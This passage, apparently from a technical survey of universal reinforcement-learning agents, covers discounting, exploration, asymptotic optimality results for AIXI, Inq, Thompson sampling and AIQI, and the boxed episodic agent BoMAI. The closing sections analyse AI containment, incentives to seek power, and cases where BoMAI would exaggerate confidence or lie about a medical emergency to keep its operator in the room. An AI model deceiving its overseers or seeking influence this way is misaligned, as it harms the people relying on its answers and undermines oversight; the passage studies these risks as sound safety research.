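The horizon has to grow because the agent needs time to explore. The proof compares the agent with a policy that acts at random for a while, estimates how the environment works, and then follows the best policy for that estimate. The random phase must grow without limit for the estimate to become exact, but its share of the remaining weight must shrink to zero. With γ = 0.99, a random phase of 100 steps takes up 63 percent of the remaining weight at any age. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), it takes up half at age 100 but only 1 percent at age 10,000. For an agent with a known lifetime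 m, Hutter lets the random phase grow like m^(2/3), which is about 10,000 steps in a lifetime of a million. The shortfall then shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/3), up to a constant factor.

The theorem does not cover AIXI itself, because AIXI's class includes the pair of environments in which the first action leads to heaven or hell, and no policy does well in both. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that, with some choices of weights, AIXI never converges to optimal behaviour. The restriction to ergodic environments is also serious. Hutter says the real world is not ergodic, because some losses are irreversible.

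*Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) considers finite MDPs in which only a single reward or transition is unknown. Even then, it can be impossible to learn which policy is best when several tie on average reward and only a finer comparison separates them. An agent that maximizes only average reward can ignore such ties.

### Settling for the worse arm

A bandit is the simplest environment in which an agent has to explore. At each step, the agent pulls one of several slot machines, or arms, and each arm's chances of paying out stay the same whatever the agent does. Even here, an agent with a bounded horizon can settle on a worse arm forever.

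Suppose arm A always pays 1/2. Arm B is either good, paying 1 with probability 0.6 at each pull, or bad, never paying. The agent initially gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. A single payout proves that B is good. Each failure multiplies the odds that B is good by 0.4, so the probability falls from 50 percent to 29, 14 and 6 percent after one, two and three failures.

Let p be the current probability that B is good. One more pull succeeds with probability 0.6p, after which the agent stays with B and earns 0.6 per step on average. If the pull fails, the agent can go back to A. The pull is worthwhile if

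0.6p · [(1 − γ) + 0.6γ] + (1 − 0.6p) · 0.5γ > 0.5

For γ = 0.99, this requires p to be above 7.6 percent, so the agent gives up on B after three failures in a row. From then on it pulls only A, learns nothing more about B, and never switches back. If B is good, its first three pulls all fail with probability 0.4³, or 6.4 percent, and the agent then earns 0.5 per step forever instead of 0.6.

| γ | Probability of a good B needed for another pull | Failures before the agent gives up | Chance of abandoning a good B |
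|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60% | never tries B | 100% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 1 | 40% |
| 0.99 | 7.6% | 3 | 6.4% |
| 0.999 | 0.83% | 6 | 0.41% |
| 0.9999 | 0.083% | 8 | 0.066% |

The agent makes no mistake by its own standard. A longer horizon makes the loss rarer, but no γ below 1 rules it out.

Economists and statisticians call this incomplete learning. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, traces the result to Rothschild, who proved it in 1974 for two arms with binary rewards. Banks and Sundaram extended it in 1992 to more general rewards, for agents that consider finitely many possibilities. In 2000 Brezzi and Lai gave a simple proof that covers both cases. According to the survey, discounting is essential to the result. Kelly proved in 1981 that the corresponding rule without discounting leads to complete learning.

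A growing horizon also solves the problem. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the current step has only 1/(t+1) of the remaining weight. At age 1,000, one more pull of B is better than never trying it again if p exceeds about 0.8 percent. At age one million, the threshold is about 0.0008 percent. However many failures the agent has seen, it eventually tries B again, and if B is good, it eventually gets a payout and switches. If B is bad, the agent's attempts become so rare that they don't affect its average. This agrees with Hutter's theorem, since bandits are a special case of ergodic MDPs.

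The problem is more severe for a universal agent because it gives many hypotheses very little weight. In the example, the agent pulls again only if the hypothesis's probability is above a threshold roughly proportional to 1 − γ, so the horizon has to double each time that probability halves. Under AIXI's initial weights, each extra bit of program length halves it. If the possible gain is 0.1 per step, even an agent with γ = 0.999999 and a horizon of 4.6 million steps won't give up half a unit of reward to test a hypothesis with a probability below about 1 in 120,000, or 17 bits.

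Declining to explore can still be sensible for a long time. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes a bandit in which one arm reliably pays slightly less than 1, one hidden arm pays 1, and all the others pay nothing. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates for the hidden arm and the reliable arm pays 0.995. The Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.99 stays with the reliable arm and loses only 5 over the first 1,000 steps. An agent that searches for the hidden arm tries about 500 arms on average and loses about 1 on nearly every try. The agent that never searches therefore falls behind only after about 100,000 steps.

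### Regret and the ability to recover

Leike and colleagues use regret to connect discounted learning to long-run reward. An agent's regret after m steps is the expected undiscounted reward of the best policy for those m steps minus the agent's own. If regret grows in proportion to m, the agent falls short by a fixed amount per step on average. If it grows more slowly than m, which is called sublinear regret, the agent's average reward approaches the best possible average.

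Leike and colleagues prove that an agent has sublinear regret under three assumptions. The agent must be asymptotically optimal in mean: the expected gap between its discounted value and the best value achievable from its current history has to tend to zero. The discount weights must be positive at every step and decrease over time, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age. Finally, the environment must be recoverable, which they define as

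sup_π | E^{π*}[V*_t] − E^π[V*_t] | → 0 as t → ∞

Here V*_t is the best discounted value achievable from step t onward, given what has happened so far. The first expectation assumes that the agent has followed the optimal policy π* until then, and the second that it has followed some other policy π. "Sup" takes the largest difference over all choices of π. In a recoverable environment, an agent's past behaviour eventually has almost no effect on how well it can do from then on.

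Geometric discounting satisfies the assumptions about the weights, but it makes recoverability a very strong requirement. For example, suppose two rooms are 69 steps apart. One room gives a reward of 1 per step, the other gives 1/2, and the walk between them gives nothing. With γ = 0.99, the best value an agent can get is 1/2 from the worse room and 1 from the better room. This difference doesn't shrink as the agent ages, so the environment is not recoverable, even though the agent can walk between the rooms at any time. An agent that starts in the worse room stays there, and its regret grows by about 1/2 per step. With a growing horizon, the walk's share of the remaining weight shrinks toward zero. Leike and colleagues note that every finite environment in which some policy leads from any state to any other is then recoverable.

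The agent in the worse room is already optimal by its own discounted measure. More exploration would not help it, because it knows about the better room and doesn't consider the walk worthwhile. Leike and colleagues note more generally that without recoverability, even the optimal discounted policy can have linear regret.

In the bandit, by contrast, the Bayes-optimal agent is not asymptotically optimal because it stops testing arm B too early. The bandit is recoverable even with a constant horizon, since past pulls don't change the arms' rewards. Thompson sampling avoids the loss without a longer horizon. It draws one environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. As long as the agent assigns some probability to B being good, it will occasionally act as if B were good. Leike, Lattimore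 and colleagues conclude in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* that every countable class of recoverable environments is learnable in this way. A designer who keeps the horizon constant can therefore recover the reward lost to incomplete learning in such environments, but not the reward lost to long setups.

The theorem also limits how fast the horizon may grow. It excludes the weights 1/(k(k+1)), whose horizon is a fixed multiple of the agent's age. An agent with these weights might repeatedly explore for a constant share of its horizon, and so spend a constant share of its life exploring. Leike and colleagues suggest the weights e^(−√t)/√t instead. At ε = 0.01, these give a horizon of about 940 steps at age 10,000 and 9,200 steps at age one million, so the horizon keeps growing but shrinks as a fraction of the agent's age. The agent is therefore slower to take on long projects;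 if the 100-step project stays open, it begins the project at about step 5,300, while the agent with weights 1/(k(k+1)) begins at step 241.

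## Asymptotic optimality under bounded and growing horizons

Asymptotic optimality is a standard for agents that have to learn their environment. An agent meets it if the gap between its discounted value and the best discounted value achievable from its current history vanishes as the agent ages. A growing horizon helps an agent earn a high average reward but makes this standard harder to meet. At least one agent with a bounded horizon meets the strictest version in every computable environment, but no deterministic agent meets even a much weaker version if its horizon grows in proportion to its age.

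### What the standard measures

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter define two versions. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a class,

V*_t − V_t → 0 as t → ∞

where V_t is the agent's own discounted value at step t and V*_t is the best achievable. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first n steps tends to zero as n grows. A weakly optimal agent may go on making serious mistakes forever, provided they take up a vanishing share of its life. When chance plays a part, both versions require convergence with probability 1.

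Leike gives an example that separates the two. One arm of a bandit always pays 1, the other always pays 0, and the agent pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. With γ = 0.99, the agent's value is at least 0.01 below the optimum at each bad pull. This happens infinitely often, so the agent is not strongly optimal. But it makes only 20 bad pulls in the first million steps, so the gaps over those steps add up to about 20 at most. That is an average of 0.00002 per step, and the average keeps falling.

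Both versions measure the agent's performance using its own discount function. An agent with γ = 0.99 that knowingly declines the 69-step project has a gap of zero at every step, although the project would double its reward. The standard therefore measures losses from ignorance but not from short-sightedness.

Asymptotic optimality is also unaffected by losses that the agent can no longer undo. If the agent's first action leads to a state with reward 0 forever, the best achievable value from then on is 0, and the agent achieves it. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as an unavoidable feature of learning in environments where some mistakes are permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, make the same point with an agent that kills itself on the first step and is still asymptotically optimal.

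### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. According to Lattimore and Hutter, Orseau's main step was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring, and the result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2. The action "down" either gives 0 forever or switches from 0 to 1 permanently at some unknown step k. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to "down" giving 0 forever and spreads the other half over all possible values of k. With γ = 0.99, a failed try of "down" loses 0.005 in discounted value. A try is worthwhile only if the probability that "down" already gives 1 is at least 1/101.

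Each failed try rules out every k up to the present, which removes at least 1/101 of the weight on the hypotheses that were still possible. No failed try can remove the half assigned to "forever", so the agent can fail at most 69 times before it gives up for good. If "down" starts to give reward 1 after the last try, the agent never finds out, because it no longer collects evidence about "down". Its predictions about "up" are perfect, but it keeps receiving 1/2 per step when it could receive 1, so its average gap tends to 1/2.

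A growing horizon keeps an agent from giving up too early in a bandit, but it is not enough for asymptotic optimality in the class of all computable environments. Some of those environments give reward only after an unbroken run of tries. If the agent's horizon is computable, the required run can lengthen along with it, so that a test always uses up a fixed share of the remaining discount weight.

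Orseau's *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) shows that AIXI can be suboptimal in this asymptotic sense, but calls its behaviour "still the most rational one". The example above supports this, because once the agent has given up, its beliefs lead it to expect that trying again would lose more reward than it gained. A different prior would make it stop at a different point, but no fixed prior makes it optimal in every computable environment.

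### Why no deterministic agent is strongly optimal

Lattimore and Hutter then asked whether any agent could do better than AIXI. They considered all deterministic computable environments and defined a policy as a function from each history to a single action, which excludes agents that act at random. In their first theorem, they proved that, for any computable discount function, no such policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.

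The proof begins with an environment where "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. It uses a run of "down" just long enough to cover more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight, which takes 29 steps for γ = 0.99. An agent about to play "down" 29 times in a row has a value of at most 3/8, while the best possible value is 1/2. A strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely often, so there is some step T after which it plays "up" at least once in any 29 consecutive steps.

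The second environment is identical until step T. After that, "up" still pays 1/2 and "down" still pays 0, but 29 consecutive "downs" unlock a reward of 1 for every "down", starting with the 29th. The agent never completes such a run, so it receives the same rewards and acts the same way in both environments. Its value stays at 1/2 or less. Playing "down" from now on would earn nothing for 28 steps and then 1 per step, which is worth 0.99^28, or about 0.755. For any computable discount function, the gap is at least 1/4 at every step after T.

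A run of 29 "downs" is well within the setup that an agent with γ = 0.99 accepts, so the agent would play them if it knew about the reward. The loss therefore does not come from short-sightedness. Exploring a little longer would not protect the agent, because the second environment is constructed after the agent's policy is fixed, and its program can contain any number T.

The theorem does not cover discount functions that no program can compute, such as Hutter's weights 2^(−K(k)). Lattimore and Hutter think strongly optimal policies probably exist for some of these functions, but expect those functions to be unrealistic.

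Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. If a program can compute the agent's next action, an environment can run that program and give a reward of 0 for the predicted action and 1 for any other. The agent then gets no reward, while the optimal value is 1. They don't consider this a serious practical problem, because the environment has to be about as complex as the agent and directed against it. But it does mean that the agents in the positive theorems below are idealized, like AIXI.

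### Exploration in bursts

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment, with probability 1. The agent has a list of all these environments and acts as if the first one that fits its history is the true one. At each step n, it also starts exploring with probability 1/n, choosing random actions for about log n steps.

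The proof has three steps:

- The true environment is somewhere on the list and always fits the history, so the agent changes its model only finitely many times. From some step on, it uses a single model ν.
- Suppose that the best policy for ν kept losing value in the true environment, so that the average gap did not vanish. The steps with a sizeable gap would then be frequent enough for infinitely many bursts to start at them. In each of these bursts, once bursts are longer than the horizon, the agent has a fixed positive chance of picking exactly the actions that are best in the true environment. With probability 1 it eventually does so. The percepts then contradict ν, and the agent drops it, although ν was supposed to be its final model.
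- The bursts take up a vanishing share of the agent's life, so they don't affect its average.

This scheme requires little exploration, only about 100 of the first million steps with natural logarithms, but it is extremely slow. For γ = 0.99, the bursts don't reach a length of 459 steps until about step 10^199, and the chance of then picking the right 460 actions in a row is about 1 in 10^138. The theorem describes what an agent can achieve in the limit and gives no useful estimate of how long learning takes.

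The bursts have to be unbroken, because an agent that explored only one step at a time would never complete the run of 29 "downs" that unlocks the higher reward. Lattimore and Hutter show that the agent can also do without randomness if it follows a fixed sequence with no computable pattern. A deterministic agent with a constant horizon can therefore be weakly optimal, provided that it is not computable.

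The burst-exploring agent succeeds where AIXI fails, which is consistent with Hutter's theorem that the Bayes-optimal agent is self-optimizing if any policy is. A self-optimizing policy in this sense must approach the optimum after every possible history, including those produced by other agents. The burst-exploring agent approaches it only on histories that result from its own exploration, so the theorem doesn't apply. Lattimore and Hutter believe that AIXI would become weakly optimal with similar bursts of exploration.

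### Why longer foresight makes learning harder

The burst-exploring agent relies on its horizon staying constant while its bursts get longer. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Lattimore and Hutter prove that in this case no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal.

In the first environment of this proof, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives slightly less, 1/2 − δ. Suppose the agent plays "down" from step t to step 2t, a period that contains about half of the weight remaining at step t. During the first half of this period, the agent's value is at least δ/4 below the optimum. That half makes up a quarter of the first 2t steps, so the agent's average value over those 2t steps is at least δ/16 too low. A weakly optimal agent can therefore do this only finitely often.

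The second environment is the same until the last such period ends. From then on, playing "down" from some step t to step 2t unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". The agent never does this, so its value stays at 1/2 or less. With δ = 1/4, switching permanently to "down" earns 1/4 per step for about half of the remaining weight and 1 per step for the other half, which is worth 5/8. The gap is at least 1/8 at every late step, so its average cannot converge to zero.

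In general, each burst of exploration has to last about as long as the agent's horizon, because a shorter burst can miss a reward that falls within the horizon. The table shows what the agent loses by exploring this long if it starts a burst with probability 1/n at step n.

| Length of a burst at step n | Steps spent exploring in the first million |
|---|---|
| log n | about 100 |
| √n | about 2,000 |
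| n | about 500,000 |

Making the longest bursts rarer does not help a deterministic agent, because each one still takes up half of the agent's life so far and raises the average gap again.

Lattimore and Hutter expected the positive theorem to extend without much difficulty to horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of age. They expected the negative theorem to extend to computable discount functions whose horizon exceeds a fixed fraction of age infinitely often. They left open everything in between, including the weights e^(−√t)/√t, whose horizon grows roughly like the square root of age.

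A later agent, BayesExp, covers most of this range. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, Lattimore and Hutter (2014) combine the Bayes-optimal policy with a separate exploring policy, which BayesExp follows for a whole effective horizon whenever it expects to learn enough. Leike reports that BayesExp is weakly optimal in any countable class of environments, including random ones, if the horizon grows more slowly than age. The dividing line for weak optimality is therefore at or near horizon growth proportional to age.

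### Agents that act at random

Thompson sampling, which acts on one randomly drawn environment at a time, is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that the expected gap between its value and the optimal value tends to zero. Leike and colleagues prove this for every countable class of environments and place no condition on the discount function, so the result holds even for the weights 1/(k(k+1)).

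This is compatible with the impossibility theorem for those weights because the two results concern different kinds of convergence. Suppose an agent starts a burst from step n to step 2n with probability 1/(n ln n). With probability 1, infinitely many bursts occur. Each burst makes up half of the agent's steps by the time it ends, so the agent's average gap keeps jumping up and the agent is not weakly optimal. But the chance that the agent is in a burst at any given step tends to zero, falling from about 5 percent at step one million to 2.5 percent at step 10^12, so the expected gap also tends to zero.

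A deterministic agent cannot benefit from this difference. In a deterministic environment, its gap at each step is a fixed number, so convergence in mean is the same as strong optimality, which the 2011 theorem rules out. For random agents, neither weak optimality nor optimality in mean implies the other. Leike and colleagues leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal.

Leike and colleagues show that the agent is not strongly optimal. In their example, staying put gives a reward of 1/2 per step. A two-step detour gives no reward unless the environment has unlocked a reward of 1 at its end. The agent can never rule out that this reward will appear later, so it starts the detour infinitely often. After the first step it would do better to turn back, but it is committed to the environment it drew and takes the second step. With γ = 0.99, its value falls about 0.005 short of the optimal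 value each time. Leike and colleagues expect that drawing a new environment at every step would solve the problem under strong assumptions about the discount function, though Leike considers this very inefficient in practice.

In 2016 it was unknown whether any random policy could be strongly optimal. Cohen and colleagues settled the question for bounded horizons with an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. In every computable environment, including random ones, Inq's gap tends to zero with probability 1.

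Inq usually takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under its current beliefs. It also considers expeditions, which are m-step plans chosen to teach it as much as possible about its environment. At each step, it follows a given expedition with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain from it, up to a maximum of 1/(m²(m+1)). It never commits to a whole expedition in advance, so to complete a ten-step expedition, Inq must choose that expedition ten separate times, each with a probability of at most 1/1,100.

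The proof relies on Inq's initial uncertainty being finite. Inq gives an environment of complexity K a weight slightly smaller than 2^(−K), which limits the total information it can expect to gain. The expected gain from expeditions of any fixed length therefore tends to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. Once even the most informative m-step plan would yield almost no information, Inq's predictions for the next m steps are nearly correct whatever it does. With a bounded horizon, a single m covers nearly all of the remaining discount weight at every age, so Inq eventually picks nearly optimal actions.

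The 2011 theorem does not apply to Inq because the value of a random policy is an average over its future choices. Suppose an agent in the up/down environment plays "down" with probability 1/ln t at each step t, independently of its other choices. Its expected loss over the coming horizon tends to zero, whereas a deterministic agent about to play 29 "downs" certainly has a low value. Yet the random agent's chance of playing 29 "downs" in a row, about (1/ln t)^29, shrinks so slowly that such runs occur infinitely often with probability 1, so it eventually unlocks the higher reward. The random agent is again very slow, needing more than 10^62 steps on average to complete its first run.

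Cohen and colleagues also tested an approximate version of Inq in simulated grids, where a single cell gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The agents used γ = 0.99 but planned only six steps ahead. On a 10 by 10 grid, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling did about equally well, but on a 20 by 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues think this is because Thompson sampling often sampled an environment in which the rewarding cell was more than six steps away, and then moved at random. Inq and BayesExp always had a reason to visit new cells nearby. These results are evidence about exploration in small environments, and the theorem about all computable environments doesn't depend on them.

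### Unbounded horizons and the 2026 result

Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. Their proof shows that Inq's prediction error for the next k steps tends to zero for every fixed k. This is not enough if k grows with the agent's age, because the horizon might grow faster than the agent can learn about events that far ahead. For example, an error of k/t at step t tends to zero for every fixed k, but it is always 1 if the agent has to predict the next t steps.

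The 2011 proof does not settle this, because a randomized agent can succeed in both environments it uses, even with the weights 1/(k(k+1)). Suppose the agent divides the period from step 2^n to step 2^(n+1) into about log₂ n equal blocks and flips a coin before each one. It plays "down" for the block if the coin lands heads, and "up" for the rest of the period once it lands tails. It plays "down" for the whole period with probability about 1/n, and since these probabilities add up to infinity, this happens infinitely often with probability 1. But at any moment, the expected share of its remaining weight that falls on "down" is at most about 4/log₂ n, which tends to zero. The agent is therefore strongly optimal in the first environment and eventually unlocks the reward in the second. Proving the suspicion would take a harder environment than the one Lattimore and Hutter used.

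The most recent positive result also requires a bounded horizon. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that predicts the discounted reward that will follow each action, given how it will behave afterwards, without modeling its environment. It picks the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability τ it picks an action at random.

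For any ε above zero, Kim and Lee can set AIQI's parameters so that its gap eventually stays at or below ε with probability 1. This is slightly weaker than strong optimality, since exploring at a constant rate always loses some value. According to Kim and Lee, the 2011 theorem rules out even this weaker guarantee for deterministic policies if ε is below 1/4.

The main assumption is that AIQI's initial set of predictors includes the correct one. This is hard to satisfy because the correct predictor depends on AIQI's own behaviour, which in turn depends on its predictors. A known solution uses a reflective oracle, an idealized device that can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Kim and Lee also add random exploration to Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that learns a model of its own behaviour, and apply their proof to the modified agent.

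The settings in the proof become more demanding as the horizon gets longer. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, AIQI has to predict rewards at least 917 steps ahead and may act at random at most once in 10,000 steps on average. For γ = 0.999, it has to predict at least 11,508 steps ahead and may act at random at most once in 100,000 steps on average. The permitted rate of exploration tends to zero as the horizon increases, so no single positive rate works for a horizon that grows without limit.

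Kim and Lee extend the result beyond geometric discounting, but only to weights whose ratio γ_{t+1}/γ_t eventually stays below some constant less than 1. This condition keeps the horizon bounded and excludes both 1/(k(k+1)) and e^(−√t)/√t, whose ratios tend to 1.

### The danger of exploring everything

An agent that meets any of these standards has to keep testing its environment, and some tests are harmful. Leike and colleagues warn that an asymptotically optimal agent has no reason to avoid traps. It even has to explore them, since a trap might hide a large reward. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) shows that any asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be incapacitated. Bounding the horizon doesn't prevent this, because Inq has a bounded horizon and still tries expeditions of every length.

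Seen this way, AIXI's decision to stop exploring looks less like a defect. An agent that thinks another test is probably useless and possibly fatal has good reason not to run it, even if that sometimes means missing a reward.

Catt describes an alternative called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a human mentor. Mentee eventually learns to do better than the mentor and asks for help less and less often. It is not asymptotically optimal, since it never tries what the mentor would not. But in simulated grids with traps, it did better than asymptotically optimal agents, which often fell into the traps.

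### The tension between foresight and learnability

Average reward calls for a growing horizon, but the learning results favour a bounded one, as the table shows.

| Agent | Guarantee | Horizon allowed by the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Burst-exploring agent | Weak, in deterministic environments | Constant |
| BayesExp | Weak | Grows more slowly than age |
| Thompson sampling | In mean | Any |
| Inq | Strong | Bounded |
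| AIQI | Gap eventually at most ε | Bounded |

Part of the advantage of a bounded horizon is that the standard is easier for a short-sighted agent to meet. Suppose that unlocking the higher reward in the up/down environment takes 1,000 "downs" in a row. For an agent with γ = 0.99, playing them is worth about 0.00004, so playing "up" forever is optimal. The agent has a gap of zero even if it never learns that the higher reward exists, though a far-sighted agent would have to find this out.

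The conflict is sharpest when the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. If the horizon grows more slowly, the agent can be both weakly optimal and optimal in mean, and it still eventually takes on long projects that remain available. It is unknown whether such an agent can be strongly optimal.

This compromise delays long-horizon incentives without removing them. Consider an agent that can, at any time, spend 200 days gaining influence and then earn double its daily reward. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)) it would begin on day 483, whereas with e^(−√t)/√t it would wait until about day 21,000, more than 57 years.

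## A universal agent confined to episodes

A slowly growing horizon only delays an agent's interest in lasting power. A designer can instead divide the agent's life into episodes and have it count only the current episode's reward. BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, is the most fully specified universal agent of this kind. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) define the agent, its physical surroundings and its prior, and prove theorems about its capability and safety. Nobody can run BoMAI, for the same reason nobody can run AIXI, but its definition is precise enough for us to separate the losses caused by the episodes from those caused by other parts of the design.

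### An episode in the sealed room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Each episode has m steps. At each step, BoMAI displays text of limited length on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. For example, the operator might ask for a research plan, enter a reward of 0.7 for the answer, and then ask for more detail. A program can replace the operator if the task is simple enough to grade automatically. Cohen and colleagues put a person in the room to widen the range of possible tasks, not to make the agent safer.

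The room has one door, and no information can leave while it is closed. The operator can press a button to open it at any time, but this ends the episode before the door opens. BoMAI then receives an empty observation and a reward of 0 for every remaining step. If the operator leaves after step 60 of a 100-step episode, BoMAI loses up to 40 units of reward. The next episode begins when an operator enters and starts it, and the door locks again.

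In the usual thought experiment about boxing an AI, the AI can talk to people outside. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says that this leaves the AI a way to gain power in the world. BoMAI's operator is inside the box with it, so BoMAI can affect the outside world only after the door opens, when it is too late to change any of that episode's rewards.

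In the comments on his forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Cohen sketched such a room as a glass box inside two concrete ones, with vacuums in between, where the operator types by blocking laser beams.

### Planning, learning and exploring

At step j of episode i, BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize the expected reward for the rest of the episode:

V = E[r_(i,j) + r_(i,j+1) + … + r_(i,m−1)]

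The steps in an episode run from 0 to m − 1 and count equally. The expectation depends on the whole history, including earlier episodes. As with a fixed lifetime, the horizon shrinks toward the end of the episode. In a 100-step episode, BoMAI would therefore start a 20-step project that raises its reward from 1/2 to 1 only before step 60.

AIXI plans with a weighted average of all its candidate environments. BoMAI picks the single most probable world-model at the start of each episode and plans as if it were true. This can lead to worse choices early on. Suppose the leading model has a probability of 40 percent and predicts a reward of 1 for answer A and 0.8 for answer B, while the other models predict 0 for A and 0.8 for B. BoMAI chooses A, though A's expected reward across all the models is only 0.4, compared with 0.8 for B. This loss shrinks with experience, because the leading model's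 predictions about BoMAI's own plans converge to the truth. Planning with one model also simplifies the safety proof, which has to cover only one model at a time.

Like Mentee, BoMAI leaves exploration to a human mentor. The mentor is a different person from the operator and chooses BoMAI's actions for an entire episode. The probability of a mentored episode is

p = min(1, η · IG)

where η is a positive constant and IG is the expected information gain, a measure of how far BoMAI expects the episode to shift its beliefs about the world and about the mentor's policy. For example, suppose it considers two models equally likely and expects a mentored episode to shift the odds to 90:10 in favour of one or the other. The gain is then about 0.37, and with η = 0.5 the mentor takes over with a probability of 18 percent.

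Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum over BoMAI's whole life. An episode is mentored with probability p, and a mentored episode yields an expected information gain of IG, so each episode yields at least p · IG on average. Since p is at most η · IG, this is at least p²/η. As with Inq, finite initial uncertainty limits the total expected gain, so the expected sum of p² is finite.

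The share of episodes the mentor controls therefore tends to zero, though the mentor may never become entirely unnecessary. If p were 1/i in episode i, the mentor would control about 14 of the first million episodes and would still be needed occasionally after that.

The proof also gives a numerical bound on the sum of p², but it is too loose to be of practical use. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) states it as η times the entropy of the prior, divided by the product of the prior weights of the true environment and the mentor's true policy. With η = 1, an entropy of 100 and weights of one in a million each, the bound is 10^14.

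### What the capability theorem guarantees

The main capability result compares BoMAI with its mentor:

lim inf_{i→∞} (V^B_i − V^h_i) ≥ 0 with probability 1

Here V^B_i is BoMAI's expected reward in episode i, and V^h_i is the mentor's expected reward if it controlled that episode from the same history. For any ε above zero, BoMAI's expected reward is therefore more than ε below the mentor's in only finitely many episodes. The theorem assumes that BoMAI's priors have finite entropy and give some weight to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy.

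The proof relies on BoMAI's predictions becoming accurate, both for its own plan and for what would happen under the mentor's control. The predictions about the mentor become accurate because otherwise mentored episodes would remain informative and p would not tend to zero. BoMAI chooses the plan with the highest predicted value, so that value is at least as high as the one predicted for the mentor's policy. Once both predictions are within ε/2 of the true values, BoMAI's plan is at most ε worse than the mentor's policy.

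This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality. If the mentor earns 60 per episode and the best possible policy earns 95, BoMAI could stay at 60 forever, because its model may remain wrong about actions that neither of them takes. The comparison also covers only one episode at a time, so it leaves out any benefit from a mentor spending one episode preparing for the next. Matching the mentor in every episode therefore doesn't mean matching a person at long projects.

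Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence, but they expect BoMAI's reward to be "vastly superhuman". They suspect that people learn only a small part of what they could from their observations, whereas BoMAI draws nearly optimal conclusions from similar data. Given enough data about cancer, it might propose groundbreaking research even if its mentor knew little about the subject. This is a conjecture about reward, which in this case depends on the operator's opinion of the proposal.

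### The safety theorem

BoMAI might mistakenly believe that power outside the room is useful to it. For example, a world-model could attribute reward to a memory cell in the computer, which somebody might tamper with after the episode. To make such models less likely, Cohen and colleagues give each model a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the amount of memory the model may use during an episode. With β = 1/2, twenty extra memory cells divide the weight by about a million. Cohen and colleagues assume that if a sufficiently accurate model makes the current episode's rewards depend on what BoMAI's actions cause outside the room, it needs more memory than the true model. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models tends to 1 as β tends to 0. The theorem does not bound how long this takes. The evidence for the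 assumption is indirect. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks, memory use increased with the size of the environment.

### What episodes take away and what they leave

BoMAI can propose an experiment in the outside world, but it cannot see the first readings and adjust the procedure within the same episode. Any test whose results it uses during the episode has to take place inside the room. Cohen suggested on the forum that an automated system could read BoMAI's text as an amino acid sequence, make the protein, measure one of its properties and set the reward accordingly. Cohen added that this would raise new questions about how well the room is sealed.

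BoMAI also has no reason to give up reward in this episode for more in later ones. Suppose exaggerating its confidence raises its reward in this episode from 70 to 75, but operators then find out and give it 5 less in each of the next ten. BoMAI will still exaggerate, even though it gains 5 and later loses 50. It also won't spend ten steps teaching the operator a useful notation unless the operator rewards the lesson or the notation helps it earn more reward before the door opens.

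As with the dam design, the reward can reflect only what people recognize when they give it. This matters little if BoMAI writes a proof that a computer can check on the spot, but much more if it recommends a drug whose side effects appear after five years. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that being correct helps BoMAI only to the extent that the operator can tell.

Because BoMAI receives zero reward after the door opens, it can also have an incentive to lie to keep the operator in the room. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. Suppose the true answer is yes, and 30 steps remain in which BoMAI expects a reward of 0.8 each. It can expect about 24 in total if it says no, but will receive at most 1 before the operator leaves if it says yes. Wei Dai later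 suggested letting the operator enter a single total reward for the episode, which would remove the incentive to keep the operator in the room.

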